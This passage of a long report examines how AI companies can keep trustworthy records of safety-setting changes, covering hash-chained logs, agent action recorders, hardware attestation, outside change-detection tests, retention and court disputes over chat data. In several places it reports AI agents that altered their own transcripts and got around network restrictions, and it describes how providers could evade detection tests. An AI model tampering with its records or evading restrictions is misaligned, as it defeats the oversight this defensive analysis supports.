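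The people who change settings should not administer the log. An engineer who can do both can loosen a filter and remove the evidence alone, but if the roles are separate, she needs an administrator's help. AI agents should not be able to write to their own records either. In the OpenAI incident, METR's investigators found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts. The company should also keep its signing keys separate from the program and the logs, since Beshane offers no protection against an attacker who can replace all three.

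Even with good separation, an attacker who controls the computer that writes the log can falsify any new entry as it is written. Fingerprints already held elsewhere still protect the older entries, which is a good reason to send fingerprints out often.

### Is an entry missing?

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes how the operator of a log might cheat by leaving something out or by adding an entry and later removing it. Hashes and outside witnesses can expose the removal, but not an event that never reached the log, because the software computes hashes only from the entries it has. If an engineer changes the threshold directly in a database and no program makes an entry, the hash chain stays the same and every proof based on it still succeeds. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

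The most direct remedy is to require a log entry before a change can take effect. The engineer asks a settings program to raise the threshold, and the program stores the entry before applying the new value. This works only if the program alone has permission to change the live setting.

The program also has to wait until the entry is on disk. Beshane tested how much this wait slows a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a written policy. For every decision, the prototype stores a record that includes a fingerprint of the exact policy text, then returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record had reached the disk or was still in temporary memory, where a crash could erase it.

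These are the typical results on one Apple computer, with four requests in progress at a time:

| What the prototype does before answering | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, keeps no record | 0.9 microseconds | about 1.7 million |
| Writes a signed record to temporary memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Waits for the record to reach the disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

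Waiting for the disk made the system more than 100 times slower than using temporary memory. Sending more requests at once did not help, because the prototype stores records one at a time to keep them in order. But nobody would notice a 16-millisecond delay when changing a safety setting. The system might even handle the chatbot's activity log, since a million messages a day averages about 12 a second, well below 242. The company would still need to allow for busy periods and the delays of a real network.

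The measurements come from one machine and one simple policy, so they show the rough size of the overhead but not what it would be for a large service. Beshane built the prototype because an earlier paper on the same system had reported speeds that its released software did not reproduce. A buyer of an audit system should therefore test the product itself, including what happens to the newest records when someone cuts the power.

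A receipt also lets the engineer or auditor who holds it demand the matching entry if the chatbot company later denies that a change took place. Beshane acknowledges that a dishonest operator could still leave recent records out before sealing a batch, or restore an older copy of the whole log that is still valid. Receipt holders and outside witnesses can catch either only if they compare what they have.

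Sequence numbers help auditors find missing records. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it checks that the stored records are numbered from 0 without gaps, and it won't open a log that jumps from 41 to 43. An auditor can make the same check on the chatbot company's change records. But the check can't detect a change that never received a number, and it can detect missing records at the end of the log only if the auditor knows the latest number.

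### When the log stops working

If Beshane's prototype can't store a record, it stops handling requests. This prevents unnoticed gaps in the record, but it would be dangerous for some safety settings. Suppose the log's disk is full when the chatbot's filter malfunctions and sends the crisis-line message to everyone. The on-call engineer needs to switch the filter off, but a strict rule would stop her. It would also stop her from restoring a safeguard that somebody had loosened by mistake.

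For their blockchain step, Bindschaedler and colleagues instead let the agent keep working if the network is unavailable, and the recorder sends the fingerprints later. Until then, a longer stretch of the log has no outside protection.

For safety settings, it would make sense to let staff tighten a safeguard or stop a system at any time, but require a stored entry before they loosen a safeguard. An emergency like the malfunctioning filter would need an override that writes to a second, independent log and alerts someone outside the team. Auditors should look closely at any period when the main log was down, because that would be a convenient time to make a change.

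### Recording what an agent does

AI agents make omissions more likely because they can take thousands of actions through many tools. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that sits between the agent and its tools and logs each call. Each entry includes the action the model proposed, the result of any policy check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent consulted, the versions of the software involved, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task.

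Recording the proposed action separately from the executed one lets an investigator see whether a safeguard changed or blocked the proposed action. The designers recommend that a human approval carry a digital signature tied to the specific action, because a program could otherwise fill in a manager's name. They leave the model's written reasoning out of the record, partly because its form varies between models and providers may forbid customers from logging it. Without that reasoning, the OpenAI and Anthropic investigations would have lost evidence they used heavily.

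With all protections on, recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. Every hundredth event took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the software also closed and signed a batch. Each event used 512 bytes instead of 272, so 100,000 events would fill about 51 MB. Most of these measurements used synthetic actions, but a check on 38 real actions by a coding agent also found little delay.

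The fixed fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks in the ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers designed both the attack and the searches, and they compared their recorder with a basic log rather than a commercial product, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice.

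None of this reveals an action that bypassed the recorder. The agents at OpenAI found ways around their network restrictions, and if an agent finds another way to reach a tool, the log can look orderly but be incomplete. Investigators should therefore also collect records from the systems the agent acted on, as OpenAI did when it combined its logs with information from Hugging Face.

### Comparing the log with the live setting

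A company can find many unlogged changes by regularly comparing its log with the running system. A small program reads the live threshold from every server and compares it with the latest value in the log. If the log's last entry gives 0.50 and a server is using 0.70, either somebody made an unlogged change or a logged one failed to take effect. This comparison would have found Knight Capital's eighth server.

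The program has to read the value the filter is using, not the settings file the filter was supposed to load it from. For some settings, it should test behaviour instead. It could send the filter a harmless test message with a known score of 0.60, which should trigger the crisis-line reply at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.70. For a network restriction, it could try to load an outside page, which is the test that was needed on Anthropic's evaluation machines.

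The program can miss a change that somebody reverses before its next run. A nightly check would miss a threshold that somebody raised and restored on the same day, while a check every five minutes would miss only changes reversed within five minutes. If the filter saves its threshold with each score, an auditor can also search the activity log for values that don't appear in the change record.

These comparisons can establish that the recorded value was the real one, but not that the recorded reason was the true one. An engineer might write "too many false alarms" when the real purpose was to reduce costs, and every hash would still match. An auditor can at least rerun the test cited as evidence, count the false alarms in the activity log, and check whether the results support the explanation.

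### Can the hardware vouch for the software?

If the company's own program makes the comparison, outsiders have to trust the company. Hardware attestation reduces the trust they need. A protected chip takes fingerprints of the software that a server loads and signs them with a key that the server's operator can't extract. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of a known version.

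Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, combines attestation with a public log. Apple publishes the fingerprints of all the system's production software in an append-only log and promises to release the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it. Before sending a request, a user's device checks that the server's signed fingerprints match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

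This makes the log entry a condition of use, which the user's own device enforces. If an Apple engineer installed an unlisted version of the software on a server, devices would refuse to send it any data. Apple also left out the remote-access tools that administrators normally use to repair servers, and running servers reject unapproved code. Without these measures, staff could change the software after a server started, and the fingerprint taken at startup would be of little use.

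The description comes from Apple, but outsiders can test much of it using the public log and the released software. Few other companies could easily copy the whole design, because Apple makes the chips, the servers' operating system and the users' devices.

Apple's fingerprints cover code and model files, so the approach would need some changes to cover safety settings. If a company built its system prompt and filter thresholds into those files, every change would require a new public entry. But the settings could change without changing the fingerprints if the server loaded them from another computer while running. xAI said that the instructions behind Grok's July 2025 posts came from code upstream of the bot, so attesting the language model alone would not have covered them.

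Publishing every threshold might also help people evade the filter. The company could publish only a fingerprint of its settings and show the full settings to a regulator. For filters that change 40 times a day, the company could attest the program that makes the adjustments and the range it must stay within.

Apple designed the system for privacy, which limits its use in an investigation. The servers delete a user's data after answering and have no general-purpose log. An investigator could establish with unusual confidence which software had been running but would find no copy of the conversation on Apple's servers. A company that needs evidence of both the software and the conversation would have to add a protected activity log.

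Attestation also does not prove that a particular answer came from a particular model. Researchers have developed mathematical proofs for this, but one such method is far too slow for a chatbot. Chauvin and colleagues note that it takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Detecting changes from the answers alone

Most AI services offer customers no attestation, so several research groups have tried to detect changes by sending a service the same requests repeatedly. Chauvin and colleagues track the model's probabilities for the first word of an answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for short inputs on which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in two different ways. For these inputs, even a tiny change to the model can make one of the two beginnings disappear.

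*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for whether a provider is secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs an authentic copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, tends to shift this measure for all the answers together, while answers from another model stand out individually. The test adjusts for the shared shift and then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

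The table below gives the main results. For the first two tests, accuracy is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Commercial services | Findings there | Accuracy in controlled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | 189, hourly for over four months; 1.7 million answers | 37 suspected changes | 0.915, on 290 altered versions of five models |
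| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | 53, daily for 23 days | 8 lasting changes | About 0.9, on altered versions of nine models |
| *API-TAIL* | 26 services assumed to be honest | False alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any service | With 10% of answers swapped and 200 requests, detection of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |

The controlled trials are the stronger evidence because the researchers made the alterations and knew the right answer, which they usually don't on commercial services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports eight changes on such services. One matched a public changelog, in which the provider Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other seven may also be real, but nobody has directly confirmed them.

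Averages also hide large differences between cases. *API-TAIL* almost always detected answers from an unrelated model. It did much worse with an older version of the advertised model, and in one setting it detected none of the 10 per cent swaps, even with 400 requests. The researchers mixed in these swaps themselves, so the results don't show how often providers cheat.

More sensitive tests tend to raise more false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also compares a service with an authentic local copy, and it reports good results against several kinds of alteration, including harmful retraining. *API-TAIL* reports that an adapted version of that test, adjusted to tolerate the ordinary differences between honest providers, caught none of the 10 per cent swaps in the main trials. That comparison comes from a competing team,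 but it illustrates a general problem, since a stricter test would flag honest providers too.

*API-TAIL* may tolerate too much for safety purposes. It treats a provider's undisclosed system prompt as legitimate variation and adjusts for it. This is reasonable for a customer who wants to know whether they are getting the model they were billed for, but the removal of a safety instruction is the kind of change the test is designed to ignore. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly for altered instructions by comparing features such as word choice and emotional tone across many answers, though it used models that are now old.

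Providers could also defeat a test by recognising it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider might spot test questions and answer them with the genuine model, or mix genuine and substituted answers to make the substitution harder to detect. A request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues use queries that look like normal traffic to avoid this problem. Providers can also obstruct tests unintentionally. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 began to reject requests for very short answers through one popular gateway, which blocked the cheapest form of Chauvin and colleagues' test there.

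### Watching the refusals

The closest outside test of a safety setting is to track what models refuse to do. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 passages from Wikipedia on 421 topics, including gun policy and subjects heavily censored in China. They repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce the passages and recorded the refusals. They also sent the passages to OpenAI's moderation service, so the same method can track a separate content filter.

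Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, which matches what OpenAI had announced and suggests that the method can detect a real policy change. The method also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1's refusals of passages related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse passages about abortion medication in early September.

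Dai and colleagues point out that the second change came at about the same time as a Texas bill on sending such medication by post. They treat the coincidence as a lead for further investigation, and the evidence supports nothing stronger. OpenAI might have reacted to the bill, adjusted a filter for another reason, or updated the model without expecting any effect on this topic, and outsiders would see the same refusals in each case.

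Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when it was very large compared with a service's normal variation, so they may have missed smaller ones. The absence of a flag therefore doesn't prove that a provider left its safeguards unchanged.

Outside tests could still help check whether a provider's log is complete. If daily tests indicate a change between 4 and 5 May but the log has no entry for those dates, either the test result is a false alarm or a record is missing, and the auditor can ask the provider which it is. The tests can't identify who or what program made the change, which setting was involved, or why it was changed, so the auditor needs the provider's change and decision records for those details.

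## How long should the records be kept, and who may read them?

An auditor who suspects that a provider changed a filter on 4 May can check the provider's records only if they still exist and the auditor is allowed to read them. The invented chatbot company could keep everything forever at little cost, but its activity log is full of things users told the chatbot in confidence.

### How much there is to store

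The chatbot handles a million messages a day. Suppose each message and its reply together take 2 KB, or about 350 words, and the scores, times and version identifiers take another 1 KB. Suppose also that a program adjusts settings 40 times a day, creating a 2 KB record each time, and that managers make five safety decisions a week, each with 1 MB of test results and correspondence attached.

| Record | One year | Ten years | Whose details it contains |
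|---|---|---|---|
| Change records | 29 MB | 0.3 GB | Staff |
| Decision records | 260 MB | 2.6 GB | Staff, and users quoted in test examples |
| Activity log | 1.1 TB | 11 TB | Users |

The activity log is about 3,800 times the size of the other two combined. But if storage costs 2 US cents per gigabyte a month, keeping ten years of records would cost only about $220 a month for the activity logs and 6 cents a month for the change and decision records. A service with a billion messages a day would pay about $220,000 a month to store its activity logs, which is probably small compared with the cost of generating the replies.

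The estimate depends heavily on how the software saves conversations. Chatbots usually send the model the whole conversation so far with each new message, so a log of full requests stores the same words many times. For a conversation of 20 exchanges, such a log would hold 420 KB instead of 40 KB. If every conversation were that long, the yearly total would rise from 1.1 TB to about 8 TB.

Agents' logs are larger still. At about four bytes per token, a run of five million tokens produces 20 MB, as much text as 10,000 of the chatbot's exchanges. But agents in an internal test usually don't talk to customers, so a company has much less reason to delete those logs to protect privacy.

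### How long harms take to surface

The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. That would have been too short for Anthropic's incident of January 2026 but long enough for the Boeing door plug, which blew out 109 days after someone opened it. In the Horizon case, almost two decades passed between the system's introduction and the judgment on whether Fujitsu could alter branch accounts.

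The trial over the Tesla crash took place six years after the accident, but people knew about the crash the day it happened. For an accident like that, a short retention period can be enough if the company immediately stops deleting the relevant records. Harms that nobody notices for months require a longer retention period from the start. A chatbot could cause both kinds of harm. A user's death might come to light within days, while a small rise in missed warnings across a million messages might take a year to show up in statistics.

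A single retention period does not suit all the records. Keeping everything for ten years would be reasonable for the record of who loosened a filter, but it would also preserve a decade of private conversations. Deleting everything after thirty days would protect those conversations but destroy the explanation for the change. It makes more sense to keep change and decision records for as long as a setting is in force and for several years afterwards, and to keep chats for a much shorter time by default.

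Staff have privacy interests too, and an engineer might not want a mistake on file for ten years. The company can make staff harder to identify by using staff numbers in the records and keeping the list of names separately.

### The rule against keeping personal data too long

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. It doesn't set a fixed period. A company can keep the data because the law requires it to keep logs or because it needs the data to defend a lawsuit, but not just because the data might be useful one day.

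Investigating accidents is a legitimate purpose, and the company could argue that it can't know in advance which chats will matter. But almost none of them will, and while they are stored, people with other purposes can get access to them, as users of ChatGPT and Character.AI have found.

### The chats OpenAI would have deleted

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. They alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer output logs since 27 December 2023, according to an order from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*.

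In January 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted. The publishers asked again, and OpenAI objected that they wanted all the data regardless of relevance. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete.

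In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) told the judge that the order required it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and institutions. In its formal objection in June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI added that no evidence in the record justified such a sweeping order. Wang had meanwhile told the company that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

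District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users might want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That seems a weak reason to keep everyone's chats, but selective deletion is also a problem for safety investigators. If users are more likely to delete their most distressing conversations, the remaining log will understate how much a filter missed.

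The two sides eventually reached an agreement, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data as of 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving output from certain agreed accounts. OpenAI wrote in an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep a set of user data from April to September 2025.

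The publishers and OpenAI next disagreed about which chats OpenAI had to hand over. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only those relevant to the publishers' claims. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer users, but it would also have let the company choose the evidence through its own search terms. Such a selection can miss a lot. METR's investigators found that OpenAI's early selection of transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. A search for known problems also can't show how common they are, because working that out requires the ordinary conversations too.

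### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company that goes bankrupt may try to sell its records. The company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The US Trustee (the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases), 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

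The states also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found none of them in the form of contract that the company filed on 5 November (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The first disclosed bidder offered $10 million, and Hong (2026) reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer (*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

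On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The sale also included users' internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave users it flagged.

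The Illinois Attorney General and the other objectors complained that the terms would free the buyer from Character.AI's privacy policy, so the buyer could ignore users' deletion requests and resell their data. Character.AI had told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The objectors also cited a federal law against sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They asked the court to reject the bidder and the terms, and argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

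The next day the judge nevertheless approved Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the lead bidder, after Character.AI had disclosed which investment firm was behind it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Smirks and Pangs won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the platform and users will keep their chat histories (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company also says in the announcement that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

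Leaving out the minors' accounts answers one of the strongest objections. But those accounts may also contain the evidence a family would need to claim later that the chatbot harmed a child. Somebody has to hold that evidence securely once the platform has a new owner, and no one is named in the announcement. The risk scores may also be needed as evidence, because they could show whether the company had flagged a user before the harm occurred.

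### Keeping evidence without keeping every word

A company can reduce the exposure by storing the chats separately from the rest of the log. The chatbot company might delete the text after six months and keep only a short entry for each message, with its time, score, threshold and version identifiers. At 200 bytes each, these entries would take up 73 GB a year, about a fifteenth of the full log. An investigator could still find out years later that a message scored 0.62 when the threshold was 0.70.

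Deleting text from a hash chain would normally break the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting in the chain only a hash of each message combined with a secret random number. If a user has saved a copy of the conversation, the company can use the hash and the random number to check whether the copy is genuine, though a single changed character will make the check fail. The GDPR may still apply to the hash if the company can link it to a person.

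After the threshold went up to 0.70, the filter let through an estimated 6,128 messages a day that it would previously have caught, of which about 140 showed real risk. If only the short entries were kept, an investigator could count these messages but could not tell cries for help from song lyrics, or rerun the filter to check whether the scores were right.

Redaction removes names and other identifying details but keeps the rest of the text, so it loses less information. But a filter may score the redacted message differently from the original, which makes redacted messages a poor basis for rerunning the filter. Redaction also protects people imperfectly, because someone who mentions their job, village and illness may be easy to recognise without a name.

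One compromise would be to keep the full text longer only for messages that scored 0.50 or above and a small random sample of the rest. That would be about 12,000 messages a day plus the sample, or a little over 1 per cent of the traffic. But these include the most private messages in the log, from the users a leak would harm most. They would need a separate encrypted store that logs every reading and that staff could open only with a second person's approval.

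### Why companies keep settings secret

Change and decision records raise fewer privacy problems, but companies have other reasons to withhold them. For example, a published threshold can help people evade a filter. Suppose a filter blocks questions about making weapons that score 0.70 or higher, and anyone can run the scoring program. A person who knows the threshold can reword a question until it scores 0.69 before sending it.

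Secrecy gives limited protection here, because the same person could find the threshold by sending messages with known scores and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Each test can halve the remaining range, so seven tests are enough to find a threshold among 100 possible values. The company can make this harder by suspending accounts that keep setting off the filter, or by keeping the scoring program private.

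The test evidence in the decision record is more dangerous to release than the threshold number. For the chatbot's threshold change, the evidence includes 48 messages the filter missed that showed real risk. The equivalent list for a weapons filter would be a set of questions that get past it. A company could reasonably publish the date, direction and reason for a change and withhold the examples.

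Companies also claim trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The claim is reasonable for a test set or a filter that took months to build. It is weaker for a threshold, which is of little use to a competitor with a different filter, and for system prompts, which xAI has published without obvious commercial harm. Settings become less sensitive once a company has replaced them, so it could publish them after a delay.

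Confidentiality also doesn't justify withholding a record from everyone. The attorneys general objected that Character.AI had shared information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble with bidders but not with the court, the states or users. A company that can show such information to prospective buyers can presumably show it to a regulator bound to keep it confidential.

### Public logs, filings, inspections and custodians

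Outsiders could get access to the record of the threshold change in several ways:

| Form of access | What outsiders would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Date, direction and reason | The published setting may differ from the live one |
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Old and new values, approver, test results | The company decides what falls within its scope |
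| On-site inspection | Whatever the inspectors may ask for, including chats | It is slow and usually follows an accident |
| Independent custodian | Nothing until an agreed event, then the full records | It costs money and creates another target for thieves |

A public log lets anyone notice when a safeguard has been loosened, including people a regulator would not think to ask. But Grok's published prompts were not enough to establish what happened in July 2025, because the fault, according to xAI, was in other code.

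Filings can contain much more, but their value depends on what the company puts in them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although X had built it into the platform. She concludes that Grok is legally either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. These filings would have given a regulator no reason to ask about Grok's safeguards.

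Inspectors can investigate what a filing leaves out, but only within the agreed terms of the inspection. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Inspection is probably the best way to examine chats, because inspectors can read them on the company's premises without taking copies.

A custodian is an outside organisation that holds an encrypted copy of the records and releases it only on conditions fixed beforehand, such as a court order. This would help most when a company fails. If the chatbot company went bankrupt, the custodian would still have its change and decision records, no matter who bought the platform. The custodian doesn't need the chats for this, and a few gigabytes of staff records would be much less attractive to attackers than millions of conversations.

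For most settings, a short public log and a full confidential filing seem a sensible minimum, with inspection for any records that include users' words. A custodian is harder to justify for a small firm with low-risk products.

### Freezing the records

An authority that suspects a problem can order a company to stop deleting relevant records. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission announced that X had to keep every internal document and all its data about Grok for the rest of the year. A spokesman summarised the message to X as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

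The Commission did not have to prove a breach before ordering X to keep documents about Grok. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive and reports that no investigation was open at the time. The order extended a 2025 order on X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* reports that in January 2025 the Commission told X to preserve documents about its recommender system, which selects the posts users see.

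The Commission opened its formal investigation 18 days after the announcement. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of bringing Grok's functions to its platform in the EU. In early December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided. The retention period announced in January then had less than a month left, so the Commission would need to extend it or rely on other duties to protect the documents. An order that lasted until the investigation closed would avoid this problem.

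An order to keep documents may also fail to preserve settings that nobody has written down. After a scandal, a company is likely to change its prompts and filters within days, and it is right to do so. The order should require the company to save a dated copy of the live configuration before changing it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

The scope of a preservation order matters as much as its date. The order in the New York Times case covered chats from a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A regulator investigating the chatbot's threshold could start with the change and decision records, which contain little private text, and then preserve the messages that scored from 0.50 up to 0.70, about 0.6 per cent of the traffic. The regulator would also need the full conversation of the user who came to harm and a random sample of lower-scoring messages, in case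 the filter had given a dangerous message a score of 0.30.

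## Do record-keeping duties change what companies do?

A preservation order is of little use if staff never wrote a useful record, and what they write depends partly on what they expect readers to do with it. If the chatbot company's head of user safety knows that a regulator may read her reason for raising the threshold to 0.70, she may think harder about the change. She may also have a lawyer word the reason, or agree to the change by phone and record no reason.

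### Signing a reason

Some experiments support the idea that people think harder when they have to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed studies in which people expected to justify their judgements to somebody else. People weighed the evidence more critically if they knew they would have to do so before they made up their minds and did not know the audience's opinion. Those who had already committed themselves tended to look for arguments in their own favour, and those who knew the audience's opinion tended to adopt it.

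Much of this research was done in laboratories, so it is a better guide to how to design a record than to how much the record will help. It suggests that the head of user safety should write down her reason before she approves the change, for a reader who has no stake in the number of false alarms. If she fills in the form a week later, she will probably use it to defend her decision.

A duty to keep records also makes a missing record easier to act on. An inspector only has to show that the entry doesn't exist, whereas without the duty a missing approval proves little, because the manager may have agreed in a meeting. For example, the FDA could object to a laboratory's disabled audit trail without proving that any test result was false. This matters in a case like the chatbot's, where it may be very hard to prove that a different threshold would have saved the user. However, a regulator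 could also find it easier to penalise a company for failing to document a harmless change than for making a reckless change and documenting it fully.

One objection is that people can meet a record-keeping duty with vague entries. "Threshold adjusted following a review of user feedback" may be true and would satisfy many forms, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from it. Managers who must approve dozens of changes a day may also stop reading them. Hospitals have had similar trouble with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Many of the overrides were justified, but people who routinely dismiss warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

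### What happened under Sarbanes-Oxley

Some of the best evidence from outside AI comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. These controls include rules on who may change the accounting software and who approves the change. An outside auditor must also check the controls at larger companies.

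*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold below which companies could delay compliance. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, which suggests that managers were less able to make their results look better than they were. They also paid much higher audit fees, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies. Companies on either side of the threshold were otherwise similar, so this is good evidence that compliance caused these effects. The study covers the first years of the rules, before regulators simplified the audit in 2007 to reduce its cost.

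Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) reached a more favourable result in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*. They studied small companies whose managers had to report on their controls but did not need an auditor to check the report. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some companies wrongly reported that their controls were sound and so did not fix them, which lowered their future earnings by an estimated $719 million. The earnings figure is less certain because the researchers used a statistical model to identify which companies had misreported.

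Even with the rules in place, many companies did not report their weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the errors were occurring. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that after such corrections, companies that had reported weak controls beforehand were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and to lose their managers and auditors than those that had not.

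This may be partly because companies with worse problems were more likely to admit them. But an earlier admission also helps plaintiffs argue that managers knew about the problem, and managers know this. If the same happened with AI, a company that recorded its doubts about a threshold of 0.70 could be worse off in court than one that recorded none. Together, the studies support having outsiders check a sample of records over only requiring companies to report on themselves.

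### Google's deleted chats

Google is an example of a company that expected its internal messages to end up in court. Its chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. After Epic Games and other plaintiffs sued Google over its Android app store, the company had a duty to preserve relevant evidence, but it left several hundred employees to decide for themselves which chats to keep.

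In March 2023, Judge James Donato of the federal court in San Francisco found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. Some employees had asked colleagues to turn off chat history before discussing sensitive subjects. Donato later told the jury in Epic's case that it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic that December, but it is not known how much the inference contributed to the verdict.

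Two other federal judges criticised Google without penalising it. In his August 2024 ruling on Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He declined to sanction the company because sanctions would not have changed his conclusions on liability. In the advertising case in April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she imposed none because she had enough other evidence to find the company liable.

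A company can have ordinary reasons to delete casual chats, and these were competition cases, not safety cases. But staff often use chats to discuss whether to go ahead with something. If the on-call staff at OpenAI had used such a system on 27 June 2026, their reasons for letting the test continue could have disappeared by the next evening. Google did not begin keeping chat history on for employees with a legal duty to preserve evidence until February 2023, after the plaintiffs had asked for sanctions.

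### OpenAI's published rules in court

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, so anyone can compare the versions to see what changed. In Raine v. OpenAI, the plaintiffs have used this public record against the company.

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and that October they added allegations about changes to the rules. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, from the family's law firm, sets out three versions:

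| Version | Wording quoted in the complaint | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
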